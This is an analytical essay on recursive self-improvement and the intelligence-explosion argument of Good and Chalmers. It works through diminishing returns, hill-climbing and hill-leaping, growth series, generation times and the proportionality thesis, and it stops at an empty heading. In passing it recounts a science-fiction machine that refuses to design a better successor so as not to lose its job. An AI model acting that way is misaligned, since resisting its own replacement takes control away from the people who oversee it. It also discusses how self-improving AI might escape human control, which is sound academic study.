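# Diminishing Returns and Recursive Self-Improvement: Hill-Climbing and Hill-Leaping in the Design of AI

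## The argument for self-improving AI and the obstacles to it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. Some people expect it to end in an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, while others expect it to slow down. Much of the disagreement is about whether the gains from one generation to the next would grow, hold steady or shrink. For example, a system 10% better than its designer might build a successor that is 15%, 10% or only 5% better than itself. Progress speeds up if the gains keep growing, but with diminishing returns they keep shrinking, so progress slows and may eventually stop.

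In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle within the process of self-improvement itself. He suggested that designers could get around them because, besides improving a design in small steps (hill-climbing), they can jump to a better design some distance away, which he called hill-leaping.

The question is now practical because AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the share passed 80% at one of those companies by May 2026.

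"Recursive self-improvement" has a narrow and a wider sense. The British government's AI Security Institute notes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that people often reserve the term for the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention. The institute calls the growing delegation of research work to AI systems "AI R&D automation", and warns that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Anthropic also uses "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor unaided, and says that nobody has achieved this yet. The wider sense, in which people may still do part of the work, is more useful for studying diminishing returns, because returns can diminish at any degree of automation.

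### Good's argument

As early as 1959, the statistician I. J. Good described self-improving AI in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of a lecture at IBM. He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was "good enough" to work on the design of an even better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" would clearly occur, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He also guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size", so the world would go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. The phrase recalls nuclear physics, where a chain reaction dies out below the critical size and grows above it.

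Six years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form people still quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

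Two of Good's side remarks bear on the size of the gains. Some of his contemporaries saw no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since having children is an easier way to produce human brains. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He offered no support for this very optimistic claim about returns. He also mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it does not want to lose its job. He thought such a machine could still improve itself gradually, beyond recognition, by acquiring new equipment.

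Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that can design a better machine makes improvement possible, but his argument doesn't establish how large each improvement will be. The next machine might improve by less than the last, and the one after that might be barely better at all.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers took Good's paragraph apart into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which of them fails. He worked with three levels. AI, in his usage, is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

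1. There will be AI (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (the amplification premise).

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and he qualified all three with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using a capacity they have, such as a war or a decision not to continue. He also treated speed as separate from intelligence, so a system that merely runs faster does not count as more intelligent.

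He gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and engineers will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster.

The extension premise rests on the idea of an extendible method, a way of making AI that designers can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is a good candidate because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the learning process to get a more capable system. Biological reproduction, the standard method of making human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible. Chalmers observed that better sex does not give people more intelligent babies. Brain emulation has a milder form of the same problem, because beyond a certain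 point a more exact copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Emulation might still help indirectly, for instance if emulated researchers running on fast hardware searched for another method that is extendible.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limits. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), answered that the extension premise only requires a method to be extendible by a small, finite amount, enough to get from AI to AI+. He expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new and better methods, so no single method would have to go all the way to AI++. This is a fair answer to McDermott, but it makes the argument depend heavily on the supply of new methods.

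The amplification premise produces the explosion. Suppose that the first AI+ exceeds its creator's intelligence by some amount δ, then builds a successor that exceeds its own by at least δ, and so on. If δ is a ratio, so that each system is (say) 10% more intelligent than the last, and AI++ requires a hundred times human intelligence, then 49 generations are enough. δ has to keep from shrinking only until the process reaches AI++. To support this, Chalmers relied on what he called a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in a system's intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

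Because many people doubt that "intelligence" names one measurable thing, Chalmers restated the argument in terms of a self-amplifying capacity instead of intelligence. A capacity is self-amplifying if a system that has more of it is also better, by at least the same proportion, at creating systems that have it. Programming ability might qualify, since a better programmer may be able to write a program that programs better. The capacity to be happy probably does not qualify, because being happier does not make a designer better at designing happy systems.

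It is easy to assume self-amplification without noticing. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences illustrated this by applying Good's argument to teaching. Suppose there were a superteacher, who taught better than every existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Few people will believe this conclusion. Chalmers questioned the step that looks weakest, replying that a teacher who is 10% better than another need not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the limits of the brain may make diminishing returns inevitable. He added that a defender of Good's argument can say that AI design differs from teaching in these respects. It may, but the defender has to show this, because the two arguments have the same form.

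### What could stop the process

On this analysis, an explosion needs a capacity that amplifies itself, a correlation between that capacity and others that people care about, and systems that put the capacity to use. Chalmers sorted the obstacles by which of these three requirements they could block.

Correlation obstacles would allow the explosion but make it uninteresting. For example, programming ability might increase rapidly while the ability to solve scientific or social problems stays roughly the same. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters mentioned earlier. Some are situational, such as disasters and resource shortages. Others are motivational, as people or AI systems may not want to build the next generation, or may prevent others from building it. Structural obstacles would stop any relevant capacity from continuing to amplify itself, even if circumstances were favorable and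 everyone wanted to build the next generation.

Chalmers ranked diminishing returns first only among structural obstacles. He regarded manifestation obstacles as the most serious kind overall, and motivational defeaters as the most likely of those.

The kinds of obstacle are not sharply separated. Chalmers counted a shortage of resources as a situational defeater, and noted that most feedback loops in nature stall because they run out of resources such as energy. But he conceded in a footnote that one might equally say that a system without the resources never had the capacity. The same ambiguity arises in present-day AI. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could hold back an explosion: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as long training runs. If each improvement takes more computing power to find than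 the one before, a company that runs short could blame either diminishing returns or limits on computing power.

Chalmers listed three overlapping structural obstacles. The first is that humans may already be at or near the limit of intelligence space, the space of possible minds. He found this hard to believe. Physics and the theory of computation impose limits, but there is little reason to think that human cognition is close to them, and it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached them. The second is failure of takeoff, in which more intelligent systems are possible but humans are not intelligent enough to create them. Good's "critical size" is a threshold of this sort. Chalmers's response to this obstacle was that people can already program, and that they seem able in principle to emulate a brain and then improve on it.

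The third obstacle is diminishing returns. In this scenario, humans create systems more intelligent than themselves, but each further increase is smaller than the last. A 10% increase leads to a 5% increase, then to 2.5%, and perhaps to nothing at all after a certain point. This obstacle is harder to dismiss than the other two, because a limit at the human level, or a takeoff point just above it, would be something of a coincidence. Diminishing returns can set in anywhere above the human level and still stop the process well short of AI++.

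### Climbing and leaping

Hill-climbing and hill-leaping are easiest to explain by picturing a design space, in which all possible designs for some device are laid out so that similar designs lie close together. Intelligence space is the design space for minds. If every point has a height that shows how good its design is, the space becomes a landscape with hills, valleys and ridges. Real designs vary in far more than two respects, so nobody can draw the true landscape, but the same terms apply.

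Aircraft engines show the difference between hill-climbing and hill-leaping. An engineer hill-climbs by making small changes to a decent piston engine, such as raising the compression, adjusting the valve timing or fitting a better supercharger, then testing each change and keeping the ones that help. This works well at first, but the improvements get smaller until no small change makes the engine any better. The design has then reached a local maximum, which means that better engines exist but none of them is nearby. A jet engine, which has no pistons, is better for fast flight. Small improvements to a piston engine do not lead to it, because many of the designs in between, with half the cylinders replaced by part of a turbine, would run worse than either engine or not run at all. The people who built the first jets hill-leapt by starting from a different principle and skipping those designs.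 Early jet engines burned a lot of fuel and wore out quickly, so engineers then began hill-climbing again from the new design.

Natural selection is the standard example of a process that cannot leap, because every intermediate organism has to survive and reproduce. Discussing genetic engineering in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce writes that natural selection could not reach whole regions of the fitness landscape (the biological version of the hill-climbing landscape) because there were gaps in the way, but that intelligent agents can "leap across" these gaps.

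In his reply to critics, Chalmers wrote that extending a method in the ordinary way is an instance of hill-climbing, and that hill-leaping can go much further. So when an extendible method reaches the top of its hill, improvement can still continue, provided that a person or an AI system finds another hill.

Whether leaping to a higher hill overcomes diminishing returns depends on why the gains shrink. If they shrink because one kind of design is nearly as good as it can get, a leap restores them. But if each new hill takes more research to find than the last, leaping has diminishing returns too. Chalmers described a designer who sees a favourable region some distance away and leaps to it, but he did not explain how the designer sees it. He allowed that some regions might be out of reach of both climbing and leaping, though he thought the two together could get far beyond ordinary human capacities.

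Chalmers's 2010 article drew 26 commentaries. In his reply, he called it "a mild disappointment" that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis or the structure of intelligence space, because he suspected that the prospects for a full-blown intelligence explosion depend largely on those two things.

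## How shrinking gains add up over many generations

Diminishing returns bring self-improvement to a halt only if the gains shrink fast enough. Three series that all begin with a 10% gain illustrate this.

In the first series, every gain is 10%, the steady growth that Chalmers's argument relies on. Compounded, these gains double capability within 8 generations and pass the hundredfold threshold for AI++ in the 49th.

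In the second series, his example of diminishing returns, the gains halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. These percentages add up to 20%, because each gain covers half the distance still left to 20%. Compounding raises the total slightly, to about 21%. The first five generations produce nearly all of this, and the infinitely many later ones together add less than one percentage point.

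In the third series, the gain is 10% divided by the number of the generation: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, 2% and so on. These gains also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit. The third and fourth gains are each at least 2.5%, so together they add at least 5%. The next four are each at least 1.25%, so they add at least another 5%, as do the next eight, the next sixteen and so on. Capability therefore eventually passes every level, but it takes about 620 generations to double, and each further doubling takes about a thousand times as many generations as the one before. At one generation per second, a hundredfold increase would take more than a hundred times the present age of the universe.

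| Gain per generation | Capability after 3 generations | After 8 | After 49 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 1.33 | 2.14 | 107 | None |
| 10% divided by the generation number | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.55 | None |
| 10%, halving each time | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

(Capability at the start is 1.)

In general, capability has a ceiling if and only if the percentage gains add up to a finite total. It may be hard to tell from the early generations whether they will. After three generations, the two shrinking series differ by about one percentage point, which would be very hard to detect in practice.

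A ceiling can also be very high. Suppose the first gain is 100% and each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before. Returns diminish from the start, and capability can never exceed about 3,500 times its initial level. But it passes 100 times the initial level in the ninth generation, forty generations sooner than it would with a constant gain of 10%. Someone who argues that diminishing returns would prevent superintelligence therefore has to say how large the first gains are and how quickly they shrink.

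### McDermott's objection

McDermott made the mathematical objection in his commentary on Chalmers's article. Chalmers quotes him as calling the argument unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". This is true of the halving series and any other in which each gain is at most a fixed fraction (below one) of the last, but not of every shrinking series, as the third one shows.

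Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the minimum increase, δ. By definition, a system that exceeds its creator by less than δ does not count as the next in the sequence. If δ is 10%, the second system in the halving series, with its gain of 5%, does not count, so the sequence ends there.

This answers the formal point, but defining the improvements doesn't show that they are possible. Chalmers conceded that one can still question the premise that each system in the sequence will produce another. McDermott could therefore restate his objection as a challenge to that premise, arguing that after some generation no system will be able to build a successor that is better by δ. The dispute would then be about what AI systems can design, and we can't settle that with arithmetic.

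*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents that can rewrite their scaffold (the prompts, tools and other software around a language model) but not the model itself. If the model sets a fixed ceiling on performance, the total gains cannot exceed the room left beneath it, so the gains must shrink towards zero. According to the paper, escaping this limit requires gains that stay above a fixed minimum, much like Chalmers's δ. This condition is stricter than mathematically necessary, because the gains in the third series have no such minimum and their total still grows without limit, though too slowly to be of much use.

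*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly. It gives the example of Self-Refine, in which a language model criticizes and revises its own answers but stops improving them after a few rounds. This resembles the halving series, but it is weak evidence about successive generations of AI, because the model itself stays the same from the first draft to the last.

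Whether gains shrink also depends on the scale. If each system adds 10 points to a starting score of 100, the gain is constant in points but falls in percentage terms, from 10% to 9.1% to 8.3%. A hundredfold increase then takes 990 generations, compared with 49 at a constant 10%. Chalmers noted in his original article that almost any measure of intelligence on which his argument works can be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, so that the argument fails. He therefore required a measure that fits people's intuitive judgments of intelligence. This is reasonable, but intuition is unlikely to be precise enough to tell a gain of 10% from one of 5%.

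### Adding up the time

Counting generations leaves out how long they take. The generation time is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the successor it helps to build. If the generation time shrinks fast enough from one generation to the next, an infinite number of generations can fit into a few years.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a process in the 1980s. In the usual simplified version, computing speed doubles after two years of research, and AI systems do the research. The doubling makes these researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then half a year, then three months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point speed has doubled infinitely many times. Chalmers called this a speed explosion and pointed out that it could happen without an intelligence explosion. He also combined the two. If each machine were 10% more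 intelligent than the last as well as twice as fast, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within the same four years.

In the original model, from *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and would halve every two years once the artificial research community was as large as the human one. He then wrote equations in which money buys artificial researchers, and the researchers make computing cheaper, so the same money buys more of them. In these equations, the number of researchers becomes infinite at a date that depends on spending. This takes about 11 years from the start of the process in his central case, and between four and five years with ten times the spending.

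Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. When one appears in science, he wrote, it usually means that the equations stop being valid before that point. He still thought the research community would very likely grow a hundredfold within those 11 years. But his model assumes that research keeps reducing costs at the same rate per researcher, so we can't use it to determine whether returns to research would diminish.

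In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord works out exactly when such a process can reach infinity. Many earlier models treat feedback as continuous, as if each improvement immediately helped produce the next. Ord compares the real process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. In AI development, a step can take months or years.

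His theorem states that capability grows without limit before some finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up to an infinite total.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations can be complete by any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, capability is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, capability has a ceiling, however many generations there are. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and capability passes every finite level within that period.

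A process cannot make up for failing one condition by doing very well on the other. Suppose generation times shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the generation number. Their sum is infinite, so capability stays finite at every date, however fast the gains grow. But if the times shrink slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n<sup>1.01</sup>, their sum is finite, and capability reaches infinity in that time even if the gains shrink as 1/n.

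Suppose first that every generation takes a year. The series with a constant 10% gain then doubles in 8 years and grows a hundredfold in 49. The third series takes about 620 years to double, and the halving series stays below its 21% ceiling. None of the three reaches infinity in a finite time.

Suppose instead that the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so that all of them together take two years. A constant 10% gain then leads to infinite capability within two years, and so does the third series. The halving series gets no higher than before, because shortening the generations doesn't increase the gain from each one.

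The result for the third series is mathematically correct but physically absurd. After 60 generations, its systems would be only 58% more capable than the first, and the next generation would have to design, build and test its successor in less time than light takes to travel one centimetre. Even if each generation improved on the last by a constant 10%, the generation that became more than a hundred times as capable as the first would last only about a tenth of a microsecond.

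However, Ord's theorem is about infinity, so a process can fail his conditions and still be very fast. If generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. But if each generation improves capability by 10%, capability would grow a hundredfold in about four and a half years, and the last generation needed would take about a week. That is much less absurd, but still extremely fast for training and testing a new AI system.

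### Why generation time may reach a floor

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are already short, such as an AI agent rewriting its scaffold, which can take seconds. A better method of pretraining (the long first stage of training a language model) takes months to develop and use, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology may take decades. But the shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, and Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if the rest stays the same. The slower loops could become much faster, though each probably has some minimum duration.

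A more capable system may not finish the next round sooner, either. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, makes this point and adds that checking improvements may require more resources. For example, a company might design a better model in half the time but spend the time saved on testing it.

Researchers can shorten training runs by making training more efficient. Tom Davidson examined this in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). When he wrote, training a leading model took about three months, and one to two years passed between major releases. If researchers double training efficiency, they can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Davidson estimated that, once AI systems did all the research, software efficiency would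 have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Accounting for retraining raised this to six times, because one of the doublings was used to shorten training runs.

The delay was larger in a second calculation, which began with 100-day training runs and software progress about ten times faster than in 2025. Under one set of assumptions, software still reached infinity with retraining, but after about 16 months instead of 5. Davidson's calculations allow training to keep getting shorter, though, and he warned that retraining could slow progress much more if companies could not spread the work over enough chips at once. If training time stops shrinking, as Ord expects, software would not reach infinity, although a great deal could happen before then.

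More research within each cycle cannot fully compensate for a fixed delay. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) modelled a research system in which an improvement must pass into a successor before it can speed up further research. He compared the strength of this feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. If the ratio is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 50% every six months, however much research is under way. In the model, self-amplification can also be strong for a while and then end as problems become harder.

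Once generation time reaches a minimum, growth depends entirely on the size of the gains. If each generation adds the same amount, capability grows in a straight line. If each adds the same percentage, growth is exponential. If the percentage keeps rising, growth could be faster than any exponential, but capability would still be finite at any given date. The third series would keep growing very slowly, and the halving series would have practically stopped after a few generations.

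Ord finds the constant percentage quite plausible. In that case, progress during an explosion would begin at the exponential rate of human research, then accelerate as AI systems shortened the loop. Once the loop could get no shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off as capability approached some limit. That limit could be far below the greatest possible intelligence, for instance if it came from the available training data or the kind of neural network in use.

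An intelligence explosion could follow this course, but Ord said in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't ignite one. Still, he warns in his paper against taking much comfort from the absence of infinity. Even if AI systems only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Speed and numbers

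Chalmers made a similar argument in 2010 as a fallback. Even if returns diminish, he wrote, a limited increase in intelligence together with a large increase in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion. In his reply to critics, he added that many copies of a fast system could work at once. This argument doesn't require a long series of intelligence gains. A system in the halving series might stop at 21% above the starting intelligence and still run a thousand times faster, in a million copies.

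Chalmers asked readers to imagine a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He thought such a being would be many levels beyond humans, perhaps as far as humans are beyond dogs, if not mice. To fit five years of work into one second, it would have to work nearly 160 million times faster than a human, and it would also have to do the work of hundreds of people at once.

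The example supports Chalmers less than it seems to, because much of the Manhattan Project was not thinking. It employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom built and ran factories, and the scientists had to wait for enough uranium and plutonium. A very fast mind might finish the calculations in a second, but it would still have to wait for the materials. AI research also has slow steps, such as training runs and experiments. A faster mind helps most in work where thinking takes up most of the time.

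Extra copies have limits too. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work and have to coordinate, so doubling their number usually less than doubles their output. And if a ceiling comes from the model itself, copying the model does not raise it. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* argues that the ceiling also applies to many agents working in parallel.

Solomonoff was more optimistic about a single large machine. Human scientists communicate through speech and writing, which carry only a small part of what each knows. The parts of one machine could share everything, so he expected a machine with n times the processing capacity to be far more than n times as productive. He offered no measurements, and AI agents that exchange written messages face some of the same limits as human colleagues. But his argument is a good reason not to assume that a million copies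 of an AI would be as badly organized as a million people.

The fallback preserves part of what makes an intelligence explosion important. Solomonoff listed a century of inventions and discoveries, including relativity, aircraft, nuclear weapons and computers, and asked what it would be like to receive them all in one year. A research community a hundred times as productive as the present one might cause a shock of that size even if no member were more intelligent than a good human scientist. Chalmers's conclusion that there will be AI++ requires more, because he stipulated that speed alone does not count as intelligence. In his reply, he accepted that the line between the two is hard to draw, and suggested separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms, then deciding which to call "intelligence". If only better algorithms count, speed and numbers still help the search for them, but how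 much depends on how hard the next improvement is to find.

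## Whether more intelligent systems are proportionately better designers

If the proportionality thesis is true, a designer that is 10% more intelligent can build systems that are at least 10% more intelligent, so the gains do not shrink. Chalmers stated the thesis with some care and called it the most crucial assumption in his argument, but he defended it in about two sentences.

### The formal version

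Let G be a number that measures some capacity of a system, such as programming ability. Let G′(x) be the highest G of any system that x can create. If humans have a G of 100, and the best programmer they can build has a G of 110, then the G′ of humans is 110.

In Chalmers's terms, G strictly tracks G′ if, whenever a system *a* has more G than a system *b*,

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

A 10% advantage in G must therefore bring at least a 10% advantage in G′. Starting from humans, G is self-amplifying if humans can create a system with more G than they have and strict tracking holds for all the systems that follow.

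In the example, the first machine has 1.1 times the G of its human designers. If strict tracking holds, the best system it can create has at least 1.1 times the G of the best system humans can create, or at least 121. That system can create one with a G of at least 133.1, and so on. But in the halving series, the first machine, at 110, can create nothing better than 115.5. It is 10% ahead of humans in G but only 5% ahead in G′, so strict tracking fails at the first step.

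Rearranging the inequality gives G′(a) / G(a) ≥ G′(b) / G(b). This means the percentage by which a system can improve on itself never falls as systems get better. Strict tracking is therefore just the denial of diminishing returns, and stating it formally gives no independent reason to believe it.

Strict tracking is not enough on its own, either. Suppose teachers can bring their pupils up to at most 90% of the teacher's skill. A teacher who is 10% better then has pupils who are 10% better, as the thesis requires, but skill still falls by 10% in every generation.

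Chalmers weakened the thesis in several ways. It needs to hold only for one class of systems, provided that people can build the first member and that members can keep creating better members of the same class. It also needs to hold only for the number of generations required to reach AI++, which he suggested limiting to about a hundred. And G need not be the capacity that people care about. If they care about another capacity H, such as scientific ability, it is enough that a sufficiently large increase in G always brings some increase in H. If a hundredfold increase in H took a thousandfold increase in G, the process would need 73 generations with a 10% increase in G each, instead of the 49 needed for a hundredfold increase in G.

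The restriction to one class of systems is reasonable, but someone still has to find that class. Today's neural networks might qualify for ten generations and then approach the best performance that networks of that kind can reach. Any further gain would then have to come from a different kind of system.

### Turing and the average person

Chalmers gave two reasons for thinking the thesis plausible, at least on an intuitive measure of intelligence. He expected a 10% increase in intelligence-related capacities to lead to "all sorts of intellectual breakthroughs", so the next generation might gain much more than 10%. He also thought that relatively small differences in people's capacity for design already lead to large differences in what they design. His example was the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who designed a computer where an average person would have designed "nothing of importance".

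The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, regards Chalmers's first reason as a restatement of the thesis, which leaves the example of Turing as its only support. This is slightly unfair, because breakthroughs would at least explain how a small gain could lead to a larger one. But Chalmers didn't say why a 10% gain should produce enough breakthroughs, or why they should continue.

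Thorstad first objects that the Turing example covers only one moment in the history of AI. Sceptics can accept that the thesis held at some point and still deny that it will hold through many rounds of self-improvement. The moment also favours Chalmers, since Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

This objection succeeds against the example, because one observation is poor evidence that growth will continue for even the 49 generations Chalmers needs. Thorstad does ask for more than that when he complains that one observation is no evidence that growth will continue "indefinitely". The objection also doesn't show that the thesis is false. Thorstad argues for that on other grounds, mainly that good ideas become harder to find.

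Thorstad's second objection is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. He thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines. Chalmers can answer that his formal version works for any capacity, so G can be design ability. Thorstad anticipates this answer and points out that the example then fails for another reason. Turing had a very high G, but his machines had no obvious ability to design anything, so their G was close to zero. It is also unclear that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, since his ability to design a computer is good evidence that it was very large.

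The second objection weakens the example more than the first does, but it weakens the thesis less, because Chalmers can restate the thesis in terms of design ability. He would then need a case in which somebody designed a better designer, and there were none in the history of computing as of 2010.

Another problem, which Thorstad doesn't mention, is that the example compares success with failure. If a task requires a certain level of ability, a person just above that level completes it and a person just below it fails, so a small difference in ability has a huge effect. This can happen whether or not returns are diminishing, and it doesn't show how much more ability the next task will require.

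### How designing AI differs from teaching

The "superteacher" parody threatens the thesis unless AI design differs from teaching in some relevant way. Chalmers did not say in detail what that difference might be.

The most important difference is probably that teachers cannot alter the brains they teach. Even a superb teacher's pupils have ordinary memories and think at ordinary speed, which limits how good they can become. An AI designer can change the learner itself, for example by giving it more memory or a better learning algorithm. Another difference is that every pupil starts from the beginning and needs many years to reach the previous generation's level, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system in minutes and improve the copy.

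However, the difference is not complete, because training a language model is a kind of teaching. Engineers train the model on examples and exercises, many of which other models now produce or mark, rather than writing its abilities into it one by one. If the model's design and computing power stay the same, its capacity to learn is limited, much as a pupil's is. We should therefore expect gains from better training alone to run out sooner than gains from redesigning the model. Being able to redesign it removes one cause of diminishing returns, but there may be others.

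### Reinvesting intelligence

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) was the most detailed attempt of that period to work out whether the thesis is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted Chalmers's statement of it and asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much intelligence an AI system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

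He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A nuclear reaction dies out if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows if k is above 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons appeared late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late ones, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

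Yudkowsky stressed that the reactor was an illustration and not an argument by analogy. He then described three views of AI that correspond to different values of k:

- **Below 1, an "intelligence fizzle".** Each equal gain in performance requires a multiplication of the work. Suppose that the gain is the logarithm of the work, so 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 3. Reinvesting the gain gives 1,003 units of work and a gain of 3.001, so it makes almost no difference.
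- **Slightly above 1, an "intelligence combustion".** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and AI systems join it and gradually speed it up. Yudkowsky attributed this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year, but he noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description.
- **Well above 1, an "intelligence explosion".** An AI system improves its own software and acquires more computing power, and the returns are large and quick enough for it to leave human abilities far behind. This was Yudkowsky's own view.

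His main evidence came from human evolution. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it increased, each advance should have taken natural selection far longer than the one before. By his rough figures, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. He admitted these are just three named points in the fossil record, and that nobody knows how much cognitive improvement lies between them. But he thought brain size, tools, campfires and throat shape suggested at least linear progress.

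He also argued from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If extra thinking brought little benefit, brains should have shrunk to save energy when mutations made them more efficient. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that better brain design made additional brain tissue more valuable.

One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger, in which case the same progress required more selection pressure. Yudkowsky accepted that selection probably did strengthen, but replied with a result from population genetics. A mutation that gives its bearer a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of half a million this takes about 875 generations. If improvements to the brain had brought much smaller advantages, most would have disappeared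 and progress would have stalled. He conceded that the advantages might overstate the cognitive gains, for instance if people competed for mates who seemed even slightly more intelligent.

This is reasonable evidence that brains did not become drastically harder to improve, but it is only indirect evidence for proportionality. Natural selection designed the brains, and it did not become more intelligent as they did. The fossil record is therefore evidence about how much a fairly steady designer can improve brains, not about how much better more intelligent systems are at design. Yudkowsky filled this gap by imagining a mind that improves itself. If steady effort gives steady progress, effort that grows with intelligence gives accelerating progress. That inference is correct, but it assumes that effort grows with intelligence, which is much of what Chalmers needed to show.

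The inference from evolution to engineering is also uncertain. Yudkowsky argued that anything blind selection could do should be easier for engineers, but he granted that their progress might follow a different pattern. Engineers might take 80 years to build an AI system at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, even though evolution completed the second step much faster than everything before it. He would be astonished by this, since most of the human brain's structure is shared with chimpanzees.

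Yudkowsky also considered whether the success of humans was a one-time gain. People can talk and write, so their discoveries accumulate, and this may explain more of the difference between humans and chimpanzees than individual intelligence does. A species can start accumulating knowledge only once. He replied that humans may have barely started, because they cannot copy skills directly from one brain to another as AI systems might. But he recognised that going from no accumulation to a little could matter far more than going from a little to a lot. He left this question open, which weakens the case for high returns.

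Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about what counts as evidence. Hanson preferred to extend trends that economists have measured, and his models left out the possibility of larger or better-designed minds. Yudkowsky thought this omission would predictably make the forecasts too low. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean considering it negligible, and that including every important factor is usually impossible. Yudkowsky admitted that he had too little data for quantitative predictions.

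Yudkowsky credited Hanson with a good general test: for any ability people expect AI to have, ask why humans don't have it already. Humans have used their intelligence to improve their thinking for thousands of years, through writing, schools and science, without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky answered that they have never been able to use the results to give themselves bigger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. As with teaching, the outcome depends on how much designers gain from being able to change the learner.

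In his commentary on Chalmers's article, Hanson objected instead that its conclusion was too weak to be significant. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, and human culture keeps developing, so he expected intelligence to increase enormously in any case. Chalmers answered that 300 years at this rate would add only 90 points, which might amount to AI+ but not to AI++. It is hard to tell whether Chalmers is right, because no one can say where superintelligence would fall on the IQ scale.

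### The problem of scale

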